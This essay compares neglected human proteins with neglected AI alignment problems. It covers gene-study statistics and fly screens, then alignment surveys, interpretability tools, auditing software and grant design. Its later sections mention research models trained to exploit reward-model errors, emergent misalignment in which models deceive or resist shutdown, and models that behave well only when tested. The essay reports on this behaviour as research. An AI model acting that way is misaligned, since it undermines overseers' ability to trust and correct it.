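There is a strong case that neglected proteins are neglected for good reason. For decades, geneticists disabled genes at random in flies and other laboratory species and followed up the ones with striking effects. They couldn't favour famous genes, because they learned only afterward which gene they had hit. Genome-wide experiments later gave laboratories long lists of unfamiliar candidates. Many scientists had a reason to look for important genes, because discovering one can make a career. On this view, scientists kept studying the genes that showed effects, and the genes they left behind are ones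 that cells hardly use, that have a close relative able to do the same job, that evolved too recently to be essential, that are hard to handle in the laboratory, or that don't matter much.

Some data support this objection. Stoeger and Amaral found that 14 percent of human genes had never appeared by name in a title or abstract by 2018. Among the genes under the strongest evolutionary pressure, which are probably the most important for survival and fertility, the figure was only 2.2 percent. The Scientist quotes Jay Shendure, a geneticist at the University of Washington, as saying "it does not make sense to invest equal effort in every gene", although he thought something was wrong with the current allocation.

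### Unimportant, intractable or not yet tractable

The objection combines three claims, and each calls for a different decision from a funder.

| Claim about a neglected protein | What a funder should do if it is true |
|---|---|
| Unimportant: losing or blocking it makes little difference to health | Leave it alone |
| Intractable: it matters, but no foreseeable method can study it or turn it into a drug target | Leave it alone, or pay for research on new methods |
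| Not yet tractable: it matters, and a missing tool or dataset is holding research back | Pay for the tool or dataset |

The claim that neglected proteins are intractable is most plausible for drug development, since many proteins may have no site where a small molecule can bind. In the 2018 count by Oprea and colleagues, 4,982 of the 7,031 Tdark proteins (71 percent) were outside the families listed separately, such as receptors, ion channels and enzymes. But Tdark included 860 enzymes other than kinases, and enzymes usually have a binding site. A protein that is hard to drug may still be easy to study, because a biologist can disable its gene without using a compound.

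Proteins of the cilia, the hair-like structures on many cells, show how a protein can be important but not yet tractable. *Functional unknomics* (Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Unknome database, identified about 750 groups of related proteins whose knownness scores had risen from zero to above 2 over the previous 12 years. Cilia were the most common theme among these groups. Faults in cilia cause several human diseases, but yeast, one of geneticists' favourite organisms, has no cilia, so research on yeast could not have revealed what these proteins do in cilia.

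Recent evolution explains only part of the neglect. Rocha and colleagues found that the least-known human proteins tend to have fewer relatives in distant species. But 68 percent of the 1,606 least-known groups have recognisable members outside the vertebrates, and 45 percent have them outside the animal kingdom.

### What predicts how much scientists study a gene

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tested whether a gene's own properties explain how many papers are written about it. They compiled 430 properties from gene and protein sequences and genome-wide experiments. They trained a machine-learning model on 90 percent of the 12,948 genes with complete data, used it to predict the number of papers on each remaining gene, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

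The table shows how well the predictions matched the real numbers. The measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Information in the model | Correlation with the number of papers |
|---|---|
| The 15 most useful properties | 0.61 |
| All 430 properties | 0.64 |
| All 430, plus the year of the first paper on the human gene | 0.75 |
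| All 430, plus the years of the first papers on related genes in other species | 0.81 |
| All 430, plus the number of papers on related genes in other species | 0.87 |

Six of the 15 most useful properties describe how much RNA or protein cells make from the gene and in how many tissues. Two are the lengths of the gene and its RNA. Two are chemical properties of the protein, its positive charge and how strongly it repels water. One is a signal sequence, which directs a new protein into the cell's export system. The other four measure how badly cells or people tolerate mutations in the gene.

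Most of these properties affected how easily biologists could work on a protein in the 1980s and 1990s. An abundant protein is easier to purify, and, as The New York Times explained, a protein that cells secrete is easier to collect than one that stays inside them. Stoeger and colleagues argue that scientists still favor the genes that were easiest to study with the methods of that time. The 16 percent of genes that had a paper by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. Even within a family of similar genes, the first member (such as AKT1) usually has more papers than the second (AKT2).

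The study doesn't cleanly separate how easy a gene is to study from how important it is, though. A gene that tolerates mutations poorly is probably important, and its effects are also easier to see in an experiment. Cells may make a lot of a protein because they need a lot of it. The correlation of 0.87 is also less informative than it looks. Scientists often study the human and mouse versions of a gene together, so both counts reflect the same interest.

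NIH spending follows the old technical advantages more closely than it follows recorded disease links. Gene properties, together with the dates of the first papers on related genes, predicted how much NIH money went to research on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Using only known disease links gave a correlation of 0.43, and combining the two sets of information gave 0.73. However, the disease records don't show how common or severe a disease is, so they may understate how much NIH responds to medical need.

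Grants for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary data, were just as concentrated on popular genes as other grants. So the need for preliminary data can't be the only thing that keeps scientists on familiar genes. Habit could explain the rest, but so could a sensible judgment that unfamiliar genes are less promising.

Stoeger and colleagues also followed the careers of junior scientists, counting them as independent researchers once they had published at least two papers as last author, usually the lab head's position. According to *Human Genes: What Makes a Hit*, a Northwestern University news article about the study, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who focused on poorly characterised genes were 50 percent less likely to become independent. This disadvantage mainly affected those who worked on the least-studied fifth of genes. Those who studied the middle fifth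 did nearly as well as those who studied the most popular fifth.

We would expect this if researchers are penalized for working on unfamiliar topics, but also if the genes yield less. The students also weren't assigned to genes at random, and those in well-funded laboratories may have been more likely to work on popular ones. From a funder's perspective, the risk to the student is much the same whichever explanation is right.

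### Evidence from human genetics

A fair test needs a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how much scientists have studied a gene. Known disease links don't meet this requirement, because the 2018 rules kept any protein with a confirmed inherited disease out of Tdark. Other measures can be biased in less obvious ways. Stoeger and Amaral give the example of essential proteins, which seemed to have more interaction partners than other proteins. A later study found no such pattern after accounting for scientists' narrow focus on certain genes.

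Intolerance to mutation is a better measure of a gene's importance. If people almost never carry a disabled copy of a gene, losing it probably harms survival or fertility. Geneticists calculate intolerance from the DNA of many people, regardless of what anyone has published about the gene, but this measure can miss genes that cause disease only after people have had children. Genome-wide association studies also cover genes that nobody has studied.

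By these two measures, the most-studied genes in Stoeger and colleagues' data were three to five times as likely to be important as the least-studied ones. In Science Connected Magazine's *Most of the Human Genome Isn't Being Actively Studied*, Stoeger put the ratio between the most-studied and least-studied tenths at about four. Understudied genes are therefore less likely to be important, as the objection predicts, but their chance of being important is still far above zero.

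The gap in attention is much larger. Stoeger and colleagues put it at 13-fold, which seems too low. By their figures, 5 percent of genes account for half of all publications, so those genes average 19 times as many publications each as the rest. Their methods section defines enrichment in doublings, and 13 doublings would be a gap of about 8,000-fold.

The ratio of attention between popular and neglected genes, which is in the thousands, isn't comparable to the ratio of importance, which is four. If 10 percent of the least-studied genes are intolerant to mutation, no other group can be more than ten times as likely to be, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. The measures also treat every intolerant gene as equally important.

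A better comparison is between genes of similar importance. Stoeger and Amaral found that since the late 1990s, new and recently named genes have received less than their share of papers, even after allowing for intolerance to mutation, effects in mice or results from association studies. For example, Stoeger and colleagues place IPO9 and ANKRD52 in a cluster with the heavily studied genes MTOR and CREBBP. Several genes in that cluster tolerate mutation poorly and are accessible to experiments, yet IPO9 and ANKRD52 were still mostly uncharacterised in 2018.

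Difficulty is also becoming a weaker reason to neglect these genes. Stoeger and colleagues calculated that 27 percent of genes had received less than one full paper's worth of attention. Public databases already held some information that could guide an experiment for 83 percent of these genes, and at least three kinds of such information for 25 percent. The understudied genes still did worse than well-studied ones on every indicator the group compared, including how often silencing them had a strong effect.

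### Evidence from cancer cells

Biologists have disabled most human genes, one at a time, in hundreds of cancer cell lines to see which genes the cells need. *Shedding light on the dark genome* (Kafita, Nkhoma and colleagues, 2023) compared the results across the Target Development Levels. A score of 0 means the cells do equally well without the gene, and −1 is typical of genes that nearly all the cells need.

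| Level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tclin | −0.10 |
| Tchem | −0.14 |
| Tbio | −0.17 |
| Tdark | −0.07 |

Cancer cells needed dark genes least on average, which again supports the objection. But the levels explained only about 1 percent of the variation in scores, so a gene's level is a poor guide to whether cancer cells need it. Cancer cells needed the targets of approved drugs only slightly more than dark genes, so a weak effect on cancer cells doesn't rule out medical value. Cells from some cancers also depended more on particular dark genes than other cancer cells did, such as NRDE2 in brain cancer and WDR7 in pancreatic cancer.

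Kafita and colleagues also report that tumours have mutations in dark genes about as often as in studied ones. This is weak evidence that dark genes matter, because tumours collect many random mutations, including in genes that do nothing. Patients whose tumours had mutations in dark genes survived for 94 months, compared with 126 for the others, but tumours with more mutations of every kind are more likely to have one in a dark gene, so the total number of mutations may explain the difference. The paper doesn't make the same comparison for well-studied genes. It also reports that 98 percent of tumours have at least one mutation in a dark gene, but its survival comparison puts fewer than half of the tumours in the group with such mutations.

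### The Unknome experiment in flies

Rocha and colleagues tested neglected fly genes by silencing them with RNA interference and looking for effects. They chose genes with a knownness score of 1 or less that also exist in humans and in at least 80 percent of sequenced animal species.

At first, 162 of the 358 genes seemed essential, because silencing any one of them killed all or nearly all of the flies. But some of the fly lines turned out during the project to have the silencing DNA inserted at a place in the genome where it does harm by itself. The group removed 98 such lines. Of the 260 genes that remained, 62 (24 percent) were essential.

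The group tested the other 198 genes in seven assays, which covered male and female fertility, wing growth, the handling of damaged proteins, climbing, and survival under starvation and chemical stress. They found effects for 59. In total, 121 of the 260 genes (47 percent) had a detectable function. *A machine learning classifier to identify and prioritise genes*, a later paper on heart development, describes this as "most" of the genes, which slightly overstates the result.

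Some of the hits may also be false positives. When the group retested seven by disrupting the genes with CRISPR, only four were confirmed. If the same proportion applied to all 59 genes, about 34 would be real hits, though seven is a small sample.

The confirmed results are impressive. One gene, CG11103, is necessary for Notch signalling, which helps determine what type of cell each cell in an embryo becomes. Five of the genes whose silencing reduced male fertility were counterparts of human genes linked to primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disorder of the cilia. Geneticists linked many new genes to this disease while the fly experiment was in progress.

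Rocha and colleagues conclude that these genes did not deserve their neglect. Their experiment shows that many neglected genes have functions, but not that studying them is as productive as studying familiar ones, because the group didn't run the same tests on a matched set of well-studied genes. They also chose widely conserved genes, which are more likely to be important, so the 47 percent can't be applied to Tdark as a whole.

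López-Varea, Ostalé and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-wide phenotypic RNAi screen in the Drosophila wing*, provide a rough comparison. They silenced 10,920 fly genes, both well known and obscure, and silencing caused death or a defective wing for 33 percent of them. The 24 percent for neglected genes counts only deaths, so the real difference may be small. The two experiments also differed in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

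### The value of the next project

Even if funders could reliably compare the importance of proteins, they still wouldn't know where to spend the next dollar. That depends on what one more project would add, and researchers may already have learned most of what there is to know about an important protein. The numbers below are invented.

| Type of protein | Projects so far | Important findings so far | Average per 100 projects | Findings from the latest 100 projects |
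|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Dark | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Projects on well-known proteins have produced more findings on average, but the recent ones have produced half as many as projects on dark proteins. If the next projects resemble the recent ones, the funder should choose dark proteins.

The result could easily favor well-known proteins instead. Better tools may keep a well-known protein productive for decades. Scientists also probably choose the most promising dark proteins first, so the next 100 projects could produce fewer than four findings. The high citation rates that Stoeger and Amaral found for early papers on new genes suggest a good yield, but they exclude projects that never produced a paper.

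A funder also has options between a full project and nothing. Suppose that 5 percent of 1,000 dark genes are important, that finding an important gene is worth $4 million to the funder, and that a full project costs $400,000 per gene and always recognises an important one. Studying every gene would cost $400 million and produce 50 discoveries worth $200 million in total, a loss of $200 million.

Now suppose a quick screen costs $5,000 per gene. It detects 80 percent of the important genes but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the others:

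1. Screening all 1,000 genes costs $5 million.
2. The screen flags 40 of the 50 important genes and 95 of the 950 unimportant ones.
3. Full projects on these 135 genes cost $54 million.
4. The 40 discoveries are worth $160 million, so the funder gains $101 million.

With these figures, studying every gene pays off only if more than 10 percent are important, but screening first lowers that threshold to about 1.5 percent. A low hit rate is therefore not a reason to reject a cheap screen. Even if the screen cost $28,000 per gene, about as much as each of the Jackson Laboratory's mouse lines, the funder would gain $78 million.

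False positives matter more than the price of the screen. If the screen wrongly flagged half of the unimportant genes, the funder would have to follow up 515 genes and would lose $51 million. The funder therefore has good reason to retest the first hits with a different method, as Rocha and colleagues did with CRISPR, before paying for full projects.

### What would settle the question

The cheapest useful step would be to use data that already exist. The knockout-mouse consortium gives every gene roughly the same tests, so it could report how often knocking out dark and well-studied genes is lethal or has other clear effects. It would need to account for how it chose which genes to test first. This comparison would measure importance better than the fly experiment, but it wouldn't show the value of further research.

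To test whether neglected proteins are neglected for good reason, a funder would have to choose genes at random, with one group drawn from well-studied genes and two from understudied ones. Every gene would get the same budget for a new project, and one of the understudied groups would also get a tested tool for each gene, such as a good antibody. The funder would decide in advance what counts as an important finding and would publish the failures.

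If the dark genes did well without the tool, scientists have been neglecting them for no good reason. If they did well only with it, they were not yet tractable. If they did poorly either way, most are probably unimportant or intractable, though a different tool might still help. The trial would need about 200 genes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 10 percent success rate from a 20 percent one. At $100,000 per gene, the size of IDG's pilot grants, three groups would cost $60 million, not counting the tools. That is more than 60 percent of what NIH spent on IDG in ten years.

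## Maps and shared tools for neglected alignment problems

A trial that picks genes at random needs a complete list of genes. No such list exists for alignment problems, but funders do have several partial maps, made by surveying researchers or sorting their papers. They also have a few shared tools that resemble open reagents, including free add-ons for looking inside language models, models with deliberately planted flaws, and software that automatically searches for bad behaviour.

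### The claim that the field picks easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, the researcher John Wentworth argued that most people in the field work where progress is easy and neglect the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He used two invented newcomers to explain why. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its answers are false. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. He has some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

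Researchers can end up concentrated on easy problems even if none of them prefers easy problems. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and that each year 10 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second produce enough results to stay. After one year, 5 remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, so the hard problem has 11 percent of the remaining researchers. After two years it has less than 2 percent.

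Wentworth also thinks that people who reach the core of a hard problem often can't see how to approach it and turn to an easier version. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

He mostly assumed his main claim and linked to earlier arguments for it. One later reviewer replied that much of what he describes is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that he was wrong about the technical background of researchers in a leading training program. Another found the post insightful but thought that people can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at one big problem. A commenter instead gave a historical explanation, saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had pioneered a theoretical approach called agent foundations, and that when it more or less declared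 defeat, many people concluded that all such work was doomed.

This dispute is much like the one over neglected proteins. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. Under his model, researchers will gather around them whether or not they are, so the crowding can't show who is right.

### What the surveys count

The yearly *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* by Arb Research is the broadest survey of the field. The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links, mostly papers and blog posts, into roughly 70 research agendas. The team searched for papers that mention AI alignment or AI safety, added the work of about 120 known researchers, and filtered the results with a language model before checking them by hand. They spent about two hours on each agenda.

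| Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to see how they fail | 57 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts) | 44 |
| Measuring what models are capable of | 34 |
| Reverse engineering how models compute | 33 |
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Debate | 6 |

These counts fit Wentworth's general claim better than his examples. In the largest agendas, a researcher can get a result from an existing model in a few months. But debate, his example of an easy topic, has fewer outputs than latent knowledge, his example of a hard one. He might answer that most of the nine papers on latent knowledge avoid the difficult part.

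Counting papers also repeats the bias that Wentworth complains about. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so Alice's failed attempt would not appear. The counts are a poor guide to trends too, because Arb Research searched harder in 2025 than in 2024, when the review had about 300 links. Arb Research puts the field's real growth at around 20 percent a year.

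Counting people might be better, but the estimates are rough. For example, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, lists the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers.

The closest thing alignment has to a protein map is Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which takes 13 problems from a 2023 list by the researcher davidad and counts the research agendas that might help with each. "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution", meaning that a system pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, has 29 agendas. The top three problems account for 62 percent of all matches between agendas and problems. No agenda is matched to the worry that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complex for people to check.

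That zero may come from how Arb Research assigned the agendas, rather than from a gap a funder should fill. Debate is meant to help people judge arguments they couldn't evaluate alone, so it could plausibly count. Agendas also count equally in these numbers, even though their sizes differ greatly. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on the routine improvement of models' behaviour after training.

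In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas from 1 to 5, and 53 took part. Importance meant how much solving the problem would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant how much progress an extra $10 million would produce within two years. Each area's score was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

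Eliciting latent knowledge averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, and ranked 39th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. This suggests that experts see the problem as important but doubt that modest funding would help soon. The result supports the reviewer who defended prioritising by tractability, though a two-year limit inevitably disadvantages hard problems.

The survey is too small to guide spending by itself. Only three or four people rated the top-ranked area, on forecasting new capabilities. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Respondents also chose which areas to rate and may have favoured their own, which O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check.

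### Why there is no agreed list of problems

Biologists agree on what the proteins are, so they can count the papers on each one and compare the counts over decades, even if they disagree about which proteins matter. Before alignment researchers can count papers this way, they have to decide what qualifies as a problem, which depends on what they think could go wrong.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of alignment. An AI system might be aligned if it reliably does what its developers want, if its use doesn't worsen harmful social trends, or if it doesn't pursue goals that could lead it to take control from people. Progress on one can set back another. For example, teaching a model to make fewer factual errors makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover might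 object because the same training makes a potentially dangerous system more competent. People mapping proteins don't face this conflict, because a better probe for one kinase doesn't make another kinase more dangerous.

These differences divide the literature. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 conference papers and reports homophily of 83.1 percent, meaning that links in the network tend to stay within one group. A map made by one group would probably show much of the other's work as missing. Even within language research, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that authors use words such as "values" and "safety" to mean different things.

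Maps also divide the same field differently. Arb Research now separates methods that look inside a model from those that don't, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one part on assessing risks and another on building trustworthy systems. Arb Research changed its main division in 2025 and expects to revise it again. To tell whether an area has grown, a funder would first have to re-sort earlier papers into the current categories.

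Alignment also lacks an independent measure of a problem's importance. Geneticists can gauge the importance of an unstudied gene by checking whether people tolerate mutations in it. Nobody can yet observe which alignment failures would cause a catastrophe, so any ranking of problems relies on argument and expert opinion.

### A graded scale for alignment problems

A funder could still borrow the form of the Target Development Levels, which sort proteins by how much is known about them. In this sketch, a problem goes into the first level whose test it passes:

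1. Applied: a developer uses a method against the problem in a released AI system, and an outside group has confirmed that it helps.
2. Treatable: an outside group has confirmed that a published method reduces the problem in at least one test model.
3. Measured: researchers can produce the problem on purpose and detect it with a public test. Alternatively, it passes two of three counts: five papers in the past year, papers from three organisations, and two public datasets or tools.
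4. Dark: the problem passes none of these tests.

In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, for instance by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The problem is at least Measured, because researchers can produce it at will and Arb Research lists 17 outputs on it. One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, explicitly asks the model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't generalise from that behaviour. If an outside group has confirmed that this works, the problem is Treatable.

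Latent knowledge is harder to place because its level depends on which definition the funder accepts. Under one definition the problem is Measured, because researchers can train a model to keep a secret and then test whether a method recovers it. Wentworth's version would be Dark, because it involves a system that can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so nobody can tell whether a method has found the truth.

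The comparison also shows that the scale favors problems that are easy to demonstrate. Emergent misalignment ranks at least as high as the older problem largely for this reason, even though Arb Research describes it as a new agenda. A funder who chose only Dark problems would avoid rewarding ease of demonstration, but would also support some problems that are Dark because they are badly posed.

The scale would be easy to game. A grantee could move a problem out of Dark by releasing two datasets that nobody uses and persuading a third organisation to publish a paper. Similarly, one more antibody in a catalogue can move a protein out of Tdark. Another grantee could define the problem so narrowly that an existing test covers it.

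A third trick, which has no equivalent for proteins, is to split a Measured problem into several. If 5 of 13 problems are Dark, the Dark share is 38 percent. Splitting one Measured problem into four raises the total to 16 and lowers the Dark share to 31 percent without any research.

Keeping the list unchanged for several years would prevent the splitting, and counting only datasets that outsiders have used would remove the incentive for empty releases. To address the problem with definitions, a funder could commission separate lists from people who disagree about the risks. A problem that is Dark on every list is a safer choice than one that is Dark on a single list.

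### Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope is probably the closest thing in alignment to a set of open reagents. Google DeepMind made it for its Gemma models, which anyone can download. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, **x**. A single number often responds to several unrelated ideas, perhaps because the model stores more ideas than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list in a form people may be able to read:

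**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**), **x̂** = *D***c**

Training sets the values of *M*, **b** and *D*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The new list **c** is much longer than **x**, but training pushes most of its entries to zero while keeping the reconstruction **x̂** close to the original. Researchers call the entries features and look at the texts that activate each one to guess what it represents.

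Training one of these networks for every layer is expensive, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues identified this cost as a barrier to research outside industry in *Gemma Scope* (2024). They released networks for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of a larger one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) extended the suite to the whole Gemma 3 family. Academic work has begun to take it up. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which studies how further training changes a model, describes how the new suite lets researchers trace behaviour back to a model's internal representations.

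Free networks let people without large computing budgets join in, but it is doubtful that they widen the range of problems studied. Sparse coding had 44 outputs in 2025, more than any other way of looking inside models. The tool may have attracted some of that work, but DeepMind built it when interest was already high, so the count has the same weakness as the early comparison of nuclear receptors. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues ranked analyzing features and circuits 60th of 76, with strong disagreement, and checking and applying such methods 13th. Only seven or eight people rated each, but they seem to have wanted better evidence that the tools work more than they wanted additional features.

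A difference-in-differences study could compare papers on Gemma 3 with papers on similar open models without a suite. It would also need to sort the papers by problem, because researchers might have switched models without doing more work on the neglected problems.

Quality is also a concern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares trained language models with networks whose settings are random. A random network has learned nothing, so it acts as a control, like a cell without the gene for the protein an antibody is supposed to detect. If features from both networks get similar scores, a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

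### Models with planted flaws

Auditors who search an ordinary model and find nothing can't tell whether the model is safe or their method is poor. They can check the method on a model with a known flaw. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

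An open model of this kind saves other laboratories the cost of training one and gives them the inside access that the fourth team lacked. Some respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey recommended such "model organisms" for finding hidden capabilities. Emergent misalignment shows how quickly researchers can take up a flaw that is easy to reproduce. The topic is new, so in that sense it widened research, but 17 outputs in about a year could also mean that many people are studying one convenient recipe.

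A planted flaw can mislead researchers, as a bad probe can, because a detection method may respond to the training that planted the flaw instead of the flaw itself. Suppose a detector flags 9 of 10 flawed models and 1 of 10 untouched ones, but also flags 8 of 10 models given the same amount of extra training on harmless text. The detector is then mostly recognising extra training. Anyone who releases a flawed model should therefore also release a copy given the same amount of extra training on harmless text, just as probe-makers supply an inactive control.

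Even a well-controlled result may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Arb Research reports that critics of tests for deception raise a related concern. They call the scenarios "artificial and contrived" and say researchers read too many human traits into models.

### Open auditing software

Petri, which Anthropic released free in October 2025, automates the conversation part of an audit:

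1. A researcher describes a behaviour or situation to test in ordinary language.
2. One model, the auditor, makes up a scenario and plays the users and software tools in it.
3. The model under test responds over many turns.
4. A third model reads the transcript and scores it for signs of trouble, such as deception.

The tool saves researchers from building each scenario and reading thousands of transcripts. Anthropic tried it on 14 models, and the UK's AI Security Institute was among the first outside users. Arb Research lists only five outputs in 2025 for the broader agenda of using AI to explain AI, which includes agents that search for a chosen behaviour.

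Because the researcher can describe almost anything, such software could help with many neglected problems, but people will probably start with the scenarios and scores that come with it, which reflect its makers' concerns. It also suits problems that show up in conversation. A respondent to the expert survey warned that researchers may find capabilities they already suspect but miss ones they haven't imagined, and an auditor that works from written instructions has the same limitation.

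### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a funder might use one to judge whether there is progress on a neglected problem. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's scores correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including those from a well-known test of truthfulness.

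This makes recent good news hard to interpret. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The models may really behave better, or they may just be better at the tasks in the tests.

A funder could judge each model's safety score against the score expected for its capability. If models typically score 5 points higher on a safety benchmark than on capability, a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 86 is only 1 point above expectation. One with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 72 is 7 points above, so its developers may have the better safety method despite the lower score.

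A benchmark whose scores rise with general capability can still measure something valuable, such as truthfulness. But developers will improve those scores anyway as they make better products, so the problem probably doesn't need a funder who specialises in neglected problems. Such a funder is more likely to be needed where scores stay flat or fall as models improve. Even on those benchmarks, a very capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only for the test.

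Few outsiders check any of this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of alignment papers in which none had been independently verified, although most were open about their limitations. Alignment has no established counterpart to the Montreal group that runs the same tests on antibodies from many suppliers. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would probably support one, since the 14 or 15 who answered rated evaluation methods above 4 for both importance and tractability, with unusually little disagreement.

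## Designing grants for neglected alignment problems

A funder could pay for independent checks of alignment tools, for new tools, or for researchers. The largest recent calls for proposals mostly fund researchers, and the topics they list partly reflect what each funder's staff already know.

### How three funders choose topics

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, started the Alignment Project in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 60 of more than 800 applications won grants. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, published its *Request for Proposals* on technical safety in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran its latest call for proposals in 2026, and Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* lists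 the call's three aims.

| | Alignment Project | Coefficient, 2025 call | Schmidt, 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Preventing dangerous actions by AI systems, or designing systems that don't attempt them | 21 areas, including hidden misbehaviour and model transparency | Forecasting misalignment, measuring and correcting it, overseeing superhuman systems |
| Money | £27 million | About $40 million planned | No total given |
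| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million | $50,000 to $5 million | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million |
| Grants made | 60, averaging about £450,000 | No full list has come to light | Decisions due in summer 2026; no list has come to light |
| Neglect as a criterion | No | Not in general, but it counted in one area | Not among the stated aims |

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists five criteria that reviewers used for first-stage proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants could show relevance by filling a gap in knowledge, but a new method for a crowded problem could score just as well. In the UK government's launch announcement, AISI's chief scientist called alignment as a whole "under-resourced", which is a reason to have the fund but doesn't help anyone choose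 between topics. AISI's *Grants* says that applicants to its separate Challenge Fund should offer research that would not happen without the money, which is closer to a test of neglect.

Coefficient marked eight of its 21 areas as favourites and set a high bar for three. Two of those three were conceptual research on the risks and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, which resemble the hard problems that Wentworth thinks the field avoids. Such proposals are difficult to judge, so a high bar may be sensible, but it also makes neglected work harder to fund. Coefficient did consider crowding in one area, where it asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders for finding features because sparse autoencoders were already the most widely studied method.

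Coefficient and the AI Security Institute (AISI) both admit that their lists of research areas lean toward what they know. Coefficient described its areas as biased toward those familiar to its evaluators. AISI explains in *Our priority research areas* that some topics have fuller descriptions mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* draws on outside experts, which may help counter this bias if the experts disagree with one another.

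Coefficient Giving uses neglectedness as a criterion more openly when it looks for projects itself. MATS, a training program for safety researchers, has a page titled *Coefficient Giving* that describes how the funder's technical team assesses the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects and pitches neglected work to potential grantees. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to take on unsolved problems "that no one owns". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* lists funding of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

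### A hypothetical $20 million program

Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend on neglected alignment problems over four years. All the amounts below are assumptions.

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Drawing up the list of problems and running the test | $1.5 million |
| 30 tools at $250,000 each | $7.5 million |
| Independent checks at $50,000 per tool | $1.5 million |
| Updating the tools for new models | $1.5 million |
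| 40 starter grants of $100,000 | $4 million |
| Eight packages of $500,000 for researchers starting their own groups | $4 million |

The funder asks three panels with different ideas of alignment to nominate problems. A problem is eligible if at least two panels think it matters, outside groups did at most 20 projects on it in the past two years, and someone can name a tool that would help and researchers who would use it. A "project" means one group's work on one problem, however many papers it produces. The funder then publishes a fixed list of 60 problems.

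The requirement for likely users is based on the history of nuclear receptors, ion channels and BRD4, where scientists had a reason to study the protein before they had a good probe. The pattern is consistent, but nobody has tested it experimentally. The requirement also excludes problems that nobody knows how to begin, so the eight larger packages are for people who work on those.

About half the money goes to tools and 40 percent to people. That is a much larger share for people than IDG put into its pilot grants, because free tools don't persuade grant panels or give young researchers jobs. Biology offers only weak guidance on the exact split, because no program has compared different splits.

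### Newcomers and established researchers

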